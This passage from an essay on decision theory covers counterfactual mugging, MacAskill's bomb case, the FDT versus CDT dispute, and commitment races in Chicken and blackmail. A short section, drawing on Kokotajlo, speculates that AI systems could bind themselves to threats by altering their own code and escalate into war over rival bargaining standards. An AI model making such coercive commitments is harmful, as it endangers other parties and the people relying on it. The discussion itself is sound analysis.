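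He calls a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem a comprehensive strategy. A decision problem includes the agent's beliefs at the time, so a strategy can respond to new evidence. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy *s* is:

CoEU(*s*) = Σ ic(*w* : *s*) × iu(*w*)

Here ic(*w* : *s*) is the agent's initial probability for the world *w* if it follows *s*, on either an evidential or a causal reading, and iu(*w*) is the initial utility of that world. The agent should perform the act that the best strategy assigns to its current situation.

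Meacham considers three readings of "initial beliefs." They could be the beliefs the agent actually started with, but he finds it arbitrary to give those such authority. He finds it more attractive to use the beliefs the agent ought to have with no evidence at all, which philosophers call ur-priors. A related option is to use the initial beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. An agent without evidence would think a meeting with Omega extremely unlikely, but this doesn't change the result. If heads and tails are equally likely given the meeting, being willing to pay still adds more expected value on heads than it costs on tails.

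Many people object that an agent should choose by its current beliefs. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. He would judge the theory by whether its recommendations match our intuitions. Intuition supports the theory in Eve's case, since we want her to avoid expulsion, but supports it much less in the mugging, where Nesov himself says that paying seems absurd once the coin has landed.

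### Predictors who reward refusal

An agent that chooses by its initial beliefs also has to consider beings other than Omega. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invents No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, with probability *p* that it is No-mega. A payer can expect (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a refuser *p* × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 33%, and the agent should refuse if the two are equally likely.

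Some commenters reply that the agent is now talking to Omega, so No-mega no longer matters. An agent that updates could say this, but it would refuse to pay anyway. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega this way, because its policy for meeting Omega also determines what No-mega would have given it. A better reply is that the agent had no reason to think No-mega nearly as likely as Omega, or that a third being who rewards payers is just as likely as No-mega and cancels it out.

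*Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* raises the same difficulty for FDT and Meacham's theory, which Schwarz groups together. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in this game, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon is more far-fetched than the original predictor. A reader replies that people often reward trustworthiness, while demons who punish it are rare. This seems true of ordinary life, and it shows that the case for paying depends partly on what kinds of forecaster the agent expected to meet.

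### What entanglement adds

The LessWrong proposal about entangled decisions applies CDT+E to a version of the problem with a $1,000 prize. Its causal graph has three logical nodes: the agent deciding whether to pay, Omega's prediction of that decision, and the agent that Omega imagines receiving the prize if the coin lands heads.

Two agents are weakly entangled if they handle the decisions in front of them alike. This connects the agent with the predicted agent, and according to the proposal, both refuse to pay because neither can gain anything. Strong entanglement requires the same behaviour in every decision, so it also connects the agent with the imagined recipient. The three then choose the combination of outputs that earns them the most money in total, so the agent pays and the recipient collects.

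A commenter remarks that the calculation doesn't seem to use the third node, and this is a serious problem. The recipient has nothing to decide, so setting its output achieves nothing. Omega's prediction determines whether there is a prize, and the weak relation already connects the prediction with the agent's decision. If the agent keeps the beliefs it held before the toss, the weak relation is therefore enough:

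Paying: 0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450

If the agent updates on tails instead, the prize has zero probability and paying is worth −$100 under both relations. As with Parfit's hitchhiker, whether the agent should pay depends on whether it updates.

The strong relation could still matter if it is meant to determine whose winnings the agent should count. An agent that cares about its whole class has a reason to give up $100 so that another member gets $1,000. But then it must care about a recipient who, as a co-author of the proposal says in the comments, never exists outside Omega's imagination. And an agent that uses the strong relation everywhere will defect against an opponent that differs from it only in its taste for chocolate.

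The same writer suggests a third definition. Agent A₁ facing decision *d*₁ is entangled with agent A₂ facing decision *d*₂ when, for every possible set of beliefs *b*:

A₁(*b*, *d*₁) = A₂(*b*, *d*₁) and A₁(*b*, *d*₂) = A₂(*b*, *d*₂)

The definition connects two agents when they would act alike in both decisions. Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma face the same decision, so a disagreement about chocolate no longer separates them. In the mugging, the agent and the imagined recipient are the same program, so they agree about everything. So the definition makes the intended connection in both cases.

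However, it isn't transitive. Suppose three programs each face one decision, and each would act as follows whatever it believed:

| Program | Decision it faces | In the Prisoner's Dilemma | In the mugging | At dessert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperates | Pays | Takes fruit |
| B | Mugging | Cooperates | Pays | Takes chocolate |
| C | Dessert | Cooperates | Pays | Takes chocolate |

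A and B are entangled because they agree about the Prisoner's Dilemma and the mugging. B and C are entangled because they agree about the mugging and dessert. But A and C disagree about dessert, so they are not entangled.

The programs therefore don't fall into separate classes. A's group contains A and B, while B's contains all three. If each program chooses the combination of acts that is best for its own group, A and B may choose different combinations, although each is supposed to be choosing for both. The proposal leaves open whether an agent would do worse in actual games without transitivity. Step 4 of CDT+E sets every node in a class together, so it would at least need a new rule for overlapping groups.

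### Is the $100 simply lost?

The writer who suggested the third definition isn't convinced that an agent should pay. He calls handing over the money an outright loss with no real purpose, and asks someone to explain exactly why he should do it.

A commenter on Nesov's post explains why you might pay. Imagine that Omega tells you it would have given you $10,000, but you refused when it simulated asking you for $100. You would wish you had been the sort of person who pays. So before you know how the coin landed, you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when Omega asks. Another commenter replies that the coin has already landed and he is on the losing side. As in the earlier cases, a causal decision theorist can want the disposition to pay without accepting it as a reason to pay.

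Another reader offers a more familiar analogy. Two tickets remain in a lottery, each costs $100, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out when the seller comes by, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most respondents think you owe Bob $100, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob is a friend you will see again, and he spent his own money on your behalf, whereas Omega has spent nothing for the agent to repay.

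A participant in a later discussion changes the game so that paying no longer leaves anyone worse off. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails. An agent that ignores outcomes it knows didn't happen refuses either way and gets nothing.

Someone objects that even such an agent might pay if it realised that it would make the same choice whether the coin landed heads or tails, because paying after one result would then be a sign that it would have paid after the other. The objector suggests asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads to weaken this link. Either way, the game shows that disregarding counterfactual outcomes can make an agent poorer however the coin lands. It doesn't show that the agent should pay in Nesov's version, where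 the policy works only if somebody loses $100.

As in the hitchhiker case, CDT might recommend paying if the agent could itself be part of the forecast. Suppose that on heads Omega simulates the agent and tells the simulation that the coin landed tails. The agent should then assign a 50% chance to being the simulation, and if it cares about the real agent's money, paying has an expected value of $4,950. The third definition's writer considers this idea but notes that it makes Omega partly a liar, because Omega tells the simulation something false.

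### A coin that could never have landed heads

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe. Nesov makes paying look even worse by stipulating that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in nearly all branches, so the agent can't take comfort in the thought that another version of it is collecting the $10,000.

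In that case it isn't obvious why the calculation should use a probability of 50%. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* argues that each result had a 50% probability for the agent until Omega announced the result. On this view, the probability depends on what the agent knew, and the physics of the coin is irrelevant. People already treat ordinary coins this way. It is reasonable to bet at even odds on a coin in the air, even though it may already be certain to land tails.

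The reply works if the agent earlier believed that either result was possible. An agent that knew from the start that the coin couldn't land heads would have had no reason to commit to paying. With a prize of $10,000, paying is the better policy only if the agent's earlier probability of heads was above 1 in 101, or about 1%. In the mugging, the agent learns about the game and the result at the same time, so it never knew the rules while still unsure of the result. The vantage point therefore has to combine the agent's earlier ignorance of the result with its present knowledge of the rules.

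### Offers from people who may be lying

In the discussion of the entanglement proposal, a commenter argues that the case for paying depends entirely on Omega's extreme trustworthiness. In real life, he says, acting on a "rational precommitment" based on information one doesn't have is typical of scams. The proposal's defender replies that Omega's honesty is part of the story, and that the real task is to describe a kind of virtue, that of acting as one would want to act across all the histories one might have had. The commenter thinks the future rewards of virtue are reason enough to be virtuous, without counting what might have happened in other versions of the present.

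Suppose that a fraction *h* of the people who offer such deals are honest and the others always claim that the coin landed tails. A policy of paying everyone is then worth $4,950 × *h* − $100 × (1 − *h*), which is positive if *h* is above about 2%. But people who always pay attract swindlers, who would soon push *h* below 2%. Judged in advance, the best policy is to pay only when there is good evidence that the offer was genuine, so someone following the retrospective rule would refuse most such requests. This addresses the worry about fraud but doesn't settle what to do if Omega really is honest.

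Some of Nesov's readers propose versions with higher stakes. In one, Omega would have revealed how to build safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, and Omega asks the agent to murder 15 people. One reply is that anyone who seems to be in this situation is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. Others answer that this is true of anyone who seems to meet Omega, whatever it asks, and that the question is what to do if one is sane.

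### A digit of π instead of a coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov (2009) replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega says that the 10,000th decimal digit of π is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would pay when the digit is even. The sums are the same as in the coin version, and an agent that has never calculated the digit would consider odd and even about equally likely. But unlike a fair coin, which could have landed heads, the digit could not have been odd.

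Omega also has a harder forecast to make. Suppose the digit is the 10,001st, which is 5, and the agent is a program that pays only if the digit is odd. Omega wants to know whether the program would pay if the digit were even. Simply running the program won't show this, because it will calculate the digit, find that it is odd and pay. Nesov has Omega edit the program so that its test for oddness returns "no". The edited program doesn't pay, so the agent gets no prize.

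A commenter asks whether the agent should also pay if Omega's question is about 0 instead of a digit of π, and how Omega would work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd. He concludes that such questions have no objective answer, because the result depends on which parts of the agent's code Omega changes. Nesov replies that the two cases differ in degree. A program's knowledge of a distant digit comes from one procedure, which Omega can replace, but knowledge of which small numbers are even affects nearly everything the program does.

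The problem becomes easier if Omega asks only what the agent would do after being told that the digit was even. Omega can then run the unedited program with that message as its input, as it can for a coin. But the agent may check the digit itself. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* argues that if the digit is in fact odd, there is no answer to what the agent would do after checking that it was even, since a correct check would show that it was odd. One could suppose that the check went wrong, but then an agent that has just checked the digit would have to doubt its own reasoning.

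The commenter who asked about 0 suggests using this doubt in another version of the simulation argument. If Omega forecasts by editing a copy of the agent's code, an agent whose calculation gives "even" can't tell whether the digit really is even or the agent is itself the edited copy. It should therefore act as if it didn't know, and pay. It doesn't have to believe that the digit could have been different.

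Mathematical facts have no date, so a vantage point can only come before the agent knows them. If probabilities in these cases only describe what an agent knew, as the defence of the deterministic coin requires, the same reasoning seems to apply to the digit. The remaining difference is that one can consistently describe a world in which the coin lands heads, by changing how someone threw it, but not a world in which the 10,000th digit of π is odd.

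The theories that recommend paying on a coin toss disagree about paying on the digit. Meacham represents beliefs as probabilities over a set of possibilities. If all of these obey mathematics, the digit is even in every one, so an agent without any evidence still assigns the prize a probability of zero and refuses. In Dai's procedure, the choice depends on what the agent's mathematical intuition has worked out by then. If the agent has already calculated the digit, it knows that no program on its list will ever pay the prize, so it also refuses. It still considers possibilities that its observations rule out, but not those that its calculations rule out. The proposal about entangled decisions avoids the problem by assuming that its causal graphs contain no uncertainty about logic or mathematics.

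One argument for paying comes from thinking about how to build other agents. Suppose an AI system that can't calculate a digit of π has to write a program that will face this version of the mugging and can easily calculate the digit. Deciding whether the program should pay if asked amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the system should write a program that pays. The program will then give Omega $100 when asked, even if the digit's parity is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

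*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes the conflict this creates. An agent too weak to calculate the digit should pay, and one that finds the digit obvious should apparently refuse, yet the weak agent would build a strong one that pays. The notes suggest that the strong agent should inherit a "logical prior", meaning the probabilities its creators gave to mathematical statements they couldn't check, and should not calculate certain things for itself. But it needs some mathematics to compare policies, so it has to know which calculations to use and which to avoid, and its creators may have been too weak to tell it.

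## The bomb case: keeping a commitment at the cost of one's life

In the earlier cases, people who acted on a commitment they had never made lost money, were ill for a day or lost some output. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which acting on such a commitment is fatal. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but it costs $100 to take.

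A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to see which box it would choose. If she predicted that the agent would choose the right box, she put a bomb in the left one. Otherwise she left it empty. She made only one mistake in every trillion trillion predictions. In a note, she told the agent that she had predicted it would choose the right box and had put the bomb in the left one. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life and will never meet another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect.

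CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the bomb.

### Before and after seeing the bomb

The story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter on MacAskill's post points out that this matters. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, it would have taken it, since doing so is free. The predictor would then almost never plant a bomb, and an agent who saw one would know the predictor had made a mistake. Even an updateless agent who saw a bomb would pay the $100, because its response to a bomb didn't affect the prediction.

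The theories disagree only if the simulation also saw the bomb and the note. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) adds that the note can be informative only if the predictor forecast what the agent would do after reading it.

Suppose she did, and suppose burning to death is as bad as losing $10,000,000. Judged before the forecast, the two policies for responding to a bomb have these expected values:

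Taking the left box: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $0 + 10⁻²⁴ × −$10,000,000 = −$10⁻¹⁷

Taking the right box: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × −$100 + 10⁻²⁴ × $0 ≈ −$100

The $0 in the second line is for the rare case in which the predictor mistakenly leaves the left box empty and the agent can take it for free. The two-step rule therefore favours the left box. Taking the left box would be the better policy even with a less accurate predictor, as long as she errs less than about once in 100,000 forecasts.

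Once the agent has seen the bomb, taking the left box is worth −$10,000,000 and taking the right box −$100.

A LessWrong reply to one of FDT's critics describes the case as similar to Parfit's hitchhiker, only more contrived. The calculations do have the same form, but the numbers are very different:

| Case | Expected gain from the disposition | Chance of having to make the sacrifice | Cost of the sacrifice |
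|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $979,010 | 99% | $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | 50% | $100 |
| Bomb | About $100 | 1 in a trillion trillion | $9,999,900 |

A traveller who pays the driver is alive because of the disposition to pay, but an agent that takes the left box after seeing the bomb in it is acting on a disposition that it knows has failed to protect it.

### Guaranteed payoffs

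MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will yield should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent shouldn't need a theory of expected utility in such a case. MacAskill answers the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of an empirical fact by saying that whatever counts as the agent's evidence has probability 1, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

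FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs in milder cases too. The traveller in the city and the player looking at two full boxes know what each act will yield, and FDT requires both to give up $1,000. So anyone who accepts FDT's reason for paying the driver has already rejected the principle.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that such lopsided stakes distort people's intuitions by tempting them to play safe. We can test this by shrinking the stakes. Suppose the left box contains a $1,000 fine instead of a bomb, and the predictor errs 1% of the time. A policy of taking the left box then costs $10 on average, and a policy of taking the right box costs $99. Once you can see the fine, though, the left box costs $900 more than the right. Taking the fine is no longer shocking, so the size of the stakes explains the shock, but a causal decision theorist will still call the choice a mistake.

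In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz describes someone who can avoid ruin by making a single payment of just $1 to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz finds this insane, since the person is already being blackmailed. But he admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

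In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) raises the odds of having to make the sacrifice. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those he predicts will painfully cut off one of their own legs thirty years later. He is right 99.9% of the time. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, even though the person has already been awake for thirty years. This is the hitchhiker's problem with a leg in place of $1,000. Nearly everyone with the recommended disposition will have to act on it, so a defender of FDT can't dismiss the sacrifice as a freak event.

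### What FDT's defenders reply

Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft, doesn't find the recommendation bizarre. He judges policies ex ante, by the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill objects with the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by their earlier beliefs, but MacAskill thinks they should obviously choose hummus.

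Demski has a good answer, which is that even by the earlier beliefs, the best policy is to eat whichever filling one turns out to like. Choosing by policy and updating lead to the same act here, as they do with Dai's urn. They lead to different acts in the bomb case because the agent's response to the bomb influences whether it is there.

Demski also holds that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a process that puts agents into it, and should judge agents by how they do across that whole process. He compares the critics to a gambler who accepts excellent odds, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. But the gambler has already lost the stake, whereas the agent is still alive and can stay alive for $100. A closer comparison is a gambler who bet on credit, lost, and could leave the casino without paying. The two sides disagree about whether that gambler has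 a reason to pay.

Other defenders stress how unlikely the situation is. In the discussion of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), one of them argues that an agent settles what its simulation did by taking the left box, so there will never have been a bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also argues from the forecast's dependence on the agent's procedure. A critic in the 2021 discussion keeps returning to the case as MacAskill tells it, in which the agent sees a bomb and has to choose.

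The critic is right that this reply doesn't address the case. It shows that agents disposed to take the left box will almost never see a bomb. But MacAskill's predictor can make mistakes, and he asks what to do if she has made one. If the agent is sure that it is the real agent, and had thought itself equally likely to take either box, it should now put the chance that it will take the left one at about one in a trillion trillion. This forecast doesn't settle which box it should take.

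The agent might also wonder whether it is the simulation, in which case taking the left box would save the real agent $100. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows it is real. He adds that a selfish simulation wouldn't care about the real agent's money anyway. The commenter who asked what the simulation saw also raises selfishness as a problem for UDT. UDT assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person is oneself, so it can't represent an agent that cares only about itself and not its copies.

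This argument gives even an unselfish agent no clear answer. Under the rule that Cooper and colleagues apply to beliefs about one's location, an agent that expects to take the right box should think it equally likely to be simulated or real, because both versions will almost certainly see a bomb. Switching to the left box would save $100 if it is simulated and lose $9,999,900 if it is real, so it should take the right box. An agent that expects to take the left box should be nearly certain that it is simulated, so it should take the left box. CDT therefore permits either choice. In the hitchhiker case, the same method favoured paying whichever choice the agent expected to make.

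*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the predictor to an extortionist who encrypts a company's data and demands $100. If refusals hurt him, he will attack only companies that he expects to pay. A company that always refuses will rarely be attacked, so refusing is a good policy even though it occasionally leads to a loss. But a real company also has to deter future extortionists, unlike the agent in the bomb case, who is the last person in the universe. The post concludes that critics judge the branch the agent is in while defenders judge the policy, and that we can't settle who is right by appealing to the word "rational". This describes the dispute fairly, but it means giving up the claim that the critics are mistaken.

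One participant in the 2021 discussion doubts that any theory could take the right box here and still do as well as FDT everywhere else. But an agent could follow FDT except when doing so would cost it more than $100,000. It would still pay the driver and Omega, and it would lose only about $100 by making an exception in the bomb case. The limit is arbitrary, and it would be disastrous in the case of the sleepers, where an agent that refused to lose a leg would probably never wake up. Still, the bomb case alone gives an agent very little reason not to have such a limit.

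### When do two processes run the same algorithm?

MacAskill argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether the predictor and the agent ran the same algorithm, even though the predictor simulated the agent. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the negative of every answer, but if people there use it to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notations. Nothing in the machines themselves determines which interpretation is correct.

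He also finds it implausible that FDT's advice should change suddenly somewhere along a series of predictors ranging from a simple physical cause to a full simulation. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT with a similar series, which starts with a smoking problem, passes through a game where the prediction is the same for every player, and ends with Newcomb's problem. Anyone who disagrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem has to say where in the series the disagreement begins. A follower of FDT can say that it begins where the prediction depends on the player's own computation, but needs a test for when that happens.

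*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers one. Two processes match if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives the other, as changing the signs does for the calculators. The agent then decides in four steps:

1. It works out which act CDT recommends and what that act is worth.
2. It looks for processes in the world that probably match its own decision-making, using ordinary tests such as comparing code or trying many inputs.
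3. For each possible match, it finds the best policy on the assumption that the other process will follow it too, allowing for the chance that the match is an illusion.
4. It adopts the best of these policies if that beats CDT's recommendation, and otherwise does what CDT recommends.

On this account, the advice does change suddenly, at the point where the agent finds a match it can use.

An example from Bentham's Bulldog challenges any such test. One predictor checks for a gene, another simulates the player, and the two always make the same forecast, including the same mistakes. FDT recommends two-boxing against the first and one-boxing against the second. Now suppose both send their forecasts to the box, and the first forecast to arrive determines whether it contains money. The player seems to have no reason to care which arrives first. A defender can reply that if the player's algorithm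 had a different output, the simulation would change but the gene would not, so the forecasts would no longer agree. But this reply again requires reasoning from a mathematical falsehood.

Schwarz objects to this by comparing it with proof by contradiction, where mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false assumption, including contradictions. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, supposing that the algorithm recommends two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. He asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who would choose a certain act, since that could be true.

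That change would remove the mathematical difficulty but would not save the agent from the bomb, because it is still better to be the kind of agent who would take the left box, judged beforehand. MacAskill accepts that a revised FDT might solve the problems about algorithms, but says that any version will violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

### Good dispositions and rational acts

Like Schwarz, MacAskill separates good dispositions from rational acts, and he explains the difference with chess. A player wins by checkmate, but has a better chance of winning by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. Similarly, a standard for judging acts can differ from the best procedure for choosing them. He takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts, and FDT to be mostly a claim about which procedure an agent should have, so he finds it odd to treat them as rivals.

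If FDT is a claim about which decision procedure to follow, whether it is right depends on what the world is like. In a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, MacAskill would want his child to follow a different procedure. He adds that nobody could run CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, and that the best procedure for a real agent would be much messier than any of them.

MacAskill proposes a "global" causal decision theory, which applies the causal standard to acts, characters, rules and anything else that can be evaluated. A person who is disposed to keep promises to drivers may then have the right character, even though paying the driver is the wrong act. He rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so no single thing is both.

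This position is coherent, but it supports the retrospective rule less than it may seem to. Global CDT evaluates a disposition only by the effects it can still have. It therefore recommends a disposition to take the left box if a predictor has yet to examine the agent. But if the agent first hears of the predictor while looking at the bomb, acquiring that disposition can only kill the agent, so global CDT recommends against both the disposition and the act.

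FDT's defenders usually answer that FDT agents get more utility, which reopens the dispute over wealth. CDT agents do better among those who see a bomb, while FDT agents do better among everyone the predictor has examined. MacAskill says that appealing to the larger group begs the question, because each theory does best by its own account of expected utility.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, as Yudkowsky did for TDT. Schwarz replies that, by this definition, a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of a box the player doesn't control. He would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, but he admits he can't prove this is the better test. The charge of begging the question applies to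 the critics too, since Guaranteed Payoffs is the principle that an agent should maximise utility given what it now knows, and FDT's defenders reject that principle.

Schwarz's next example has no predictor. Someone is certain that having children would make them miserable, and has reason to think that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a life without children is worth 100, a life with them 10 and never existing 0. If FDT advised against having children, there would be a 5% chance that the father had one anyway. FDT then values having children at 10 and not having them at 0.05 × 100 = 5. So it recommends having children, and therefore a miserable life, to someone who already exists and could have a good one. A reader replies that following FDT makes one more likely to exist. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better here.

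Schwarz wrote his critique after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. Levinstein and Soares later published a version of the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy* as *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) finds no consensus in the wider debate over whether CDT or EDT better captures rational behaviour when an accurate predictor is involved.

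Schwarz also suggests that changing what agents want is another way to get them to refuse blackmail. If a proud person would rather be ruined than give in, CDT recommends refusing. Loyalty to one's past self could work the same way. If that loyalty is worth $50,000 to an agent, CDT will recommend paying the driver and Omega, but not taking the bomb.

### Commitment theory

Elias Schmied tries to end this stalemate in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (8 July 2026). He keeps FDT's verdicts but drops the claim that they are about rational choice. He makes a blanket promise, "the great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, and this also covers the bomb case.

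Schmied rewrites the case so that the predictor explicitly forecasts what the agent will do on seeing a bomb, and taking the right box means spending some hours cleaning up glitter instead of paying $100. His agent is terrified and reaches for the right box, but can't bring itself to take it. It works out that its past self would have accepted a tiny risk of death to avoid the cleaning, and it burns to death rather than betray that self. Schmied regards this as a kind of honour. He thinks people can bind themselves in this way, as when someone resolves at night to get up early, but he leaves open whether anyone could keep such a commitment in front of a bomb.

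On this framing, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies how people should make their future selves act irrationally. Schmied prefers this to global CDT, which he thinks fails in the counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin. Once the agent knows that the coin could never have landed heads, the prize no longer counts in favour of any disposition. Meacham's cohesive decision theory avoids that problem, but it implies that taking the bomb is rational.

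A commenter whom Schmied greets as Wei, presumably Wei Dai, objects that this stops contesting what "rational" means, which matters more to him than making particular recommendations easier to accept. He takes rationality to be about what one ought to do. He doesn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational, because a simpler theory may still be possible, on which they should always do what is rational. Schmied suggests that rationality could have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. The commenter worries that such compromises will persuade more people in the short run but leave the concepts more confused in the long run.

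Dividing rationality into two facets doesn't remove the conflict either, since one facet supports each box and an agent looking at the bomb still needs to know which takes priority. Schmied presents this view but thinks it fails in the end, because nobody can avoid metaphysical questions about which possibilities are real. He considers the usual LessWrong position closer to the truth.

Some readers accept the great commitment only up to a point. One would give up a few hundred dollars for the sake of a past self but would not burn to death. Another writes a different ending, in which the agent concludes that its commitment was weaker than it had believed and that the predictor knew this. The agent then takes the right box in shame. That ending is far more probable than Schmied's, because the predictor so rarely errs.

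Another reader argues that nobody can be confident enough in any decision theory to take the bomb. The left box is better by about $100 according to FDT, and the right box is better by $9,999,900 according to CDT. If it makes sense to weigh these sums against each other, an agent should take the left box only if it is more than 99.999% confident in FDT. Even someone convinced of FDT should therefore probably refuse the bomb, although slight confidence in FDT would be enough to justify one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

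If Schmied's framing is right, decision theorists don't need to build retrospective commitment into their theories. The entanglement proposal is an attempt to extend CDT so that the rational act is the one the agent would have committed itself to. Under commitment theory, CDT or EDT could keep its own account of rational acts, and decision theorists would instead specify formally what the great commitment covers, including the vantage point from which to judge it. But this leaves out agents who never made the great commitment, and the retrospective rule matters most for them. When such an agent sees the bomb, it has no promise to keep, and loyalty to its past self is a weak reason to burn to death.

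## Threats: when both sides act on earlier commitments

The driver in the desert, Omega and the bomb's predictor all follow fixed rules, so an agent facing one of them can ask which commitment would have served it best without worrying that the other side is asking the same question. When two rivals both follow the retrospective rule, each has to consider that the other is also choosing the commitment that would have served it best.

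In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each has to swerve or drive straight. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, use a version in which a crash costs each driver 10, giving way costs 1, and a driver who makes the other give way loses nothing. Suppose also that each loses 0.5 if both swerve:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
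|---|---|---|
| Player swerves | −0.5 each | −1 for the player, 0 for the other |
| Player goes straight | 0 for the player, −1 for the other | −10 each |

If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, she can only choose between swerving, for −1, and crashing, for −10. CDT and EDT both tell her to swerve, so the driver without a wheel wins. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

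Now suppose that both drivers still have their wheels, and each asks what it would have been rational to commit to before learning anything about the other. Each would have put the chance that the other goes straight no matter what at 3%. Otherwise the other is a responder, who foresees a commitment to go straight and yields to it. Two responders both swerve. The two policies then have these expected values:

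Going straight regardless: 0.97 × 0 + 0.03 × −10 = −0.3

Responding: 0.97 × −0.5 + 0.03 × −1 = −0.515

Going straight is the better policy when that chance is below 1 in 19, or about 5.3%. So under the two-step rule, both drivers go straight and each loses 10.

Two drivers who follow CDT+E would avoid a collision if each could prove that the other runs the same program. Their choices would then be entangled, so each would compare −10 for both going straight with −0.5 for both swerving, and would swerve. But most rivals can't match their own reasoning to the other side's in this way.

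### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what happens when agents of this kind try to commit first. He is concerned with consequentialists, meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up, even malicious ones. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

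Whether an agent commits "first" here depends on what it has learned about the others, not on clock time. Each agent gradually learns about the others while making its own choices, and it gives in to the commitments it has learned about so far. Becoming updateless is therefore powerful, because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once. An agent that fixes its policy from an earlier vantage point has fewer of its rivals' commitments to take into account, but it also knows less about everything else.

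Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players would both gain by leaving a growing pot alone, but each wants to take it just before the other does. Consequentialists would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each benefits individually from committing sooner. Intelligent agents might therefore make such stupid commitments before they are wise enough to know better, which is his answer to people who think they never would.

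The commitments need not be aggressive. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies, disagree about what counts as bullying, and end up at war. Suppose two parties are dividing $100, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received, which is $66.67 for the first and $33.33 for the second. If each party has committed to the standard that favours it, their demands add up to $116.67, and each sees the other as a bully.

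Serious threats and costly fights may be fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that AI systems could be different, because a program could bind itself just by altering its code, other agents might find it easier to verify such a commitment, and some AI systems may have less reason than people to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He says he holds these claims weakly. He also says that he resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't really commit himself to anything at the time.

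### Refusing blackmail

The retrospective rule looks better when only one side has something to fear. Suppose a blackmailer has a photograph whose publication would cost the victim $10,000, and he demands $1,000. He forecasts who will pay, is right 95% of the time, and threatens only people he expects to pay. If they refuse, he publishes. Judged before his forecast, the victim's policies have these expected values:

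Paying: 0.95 × −$1,000 = −$950

Refusing: 0.05 × −$10,000 = −$500

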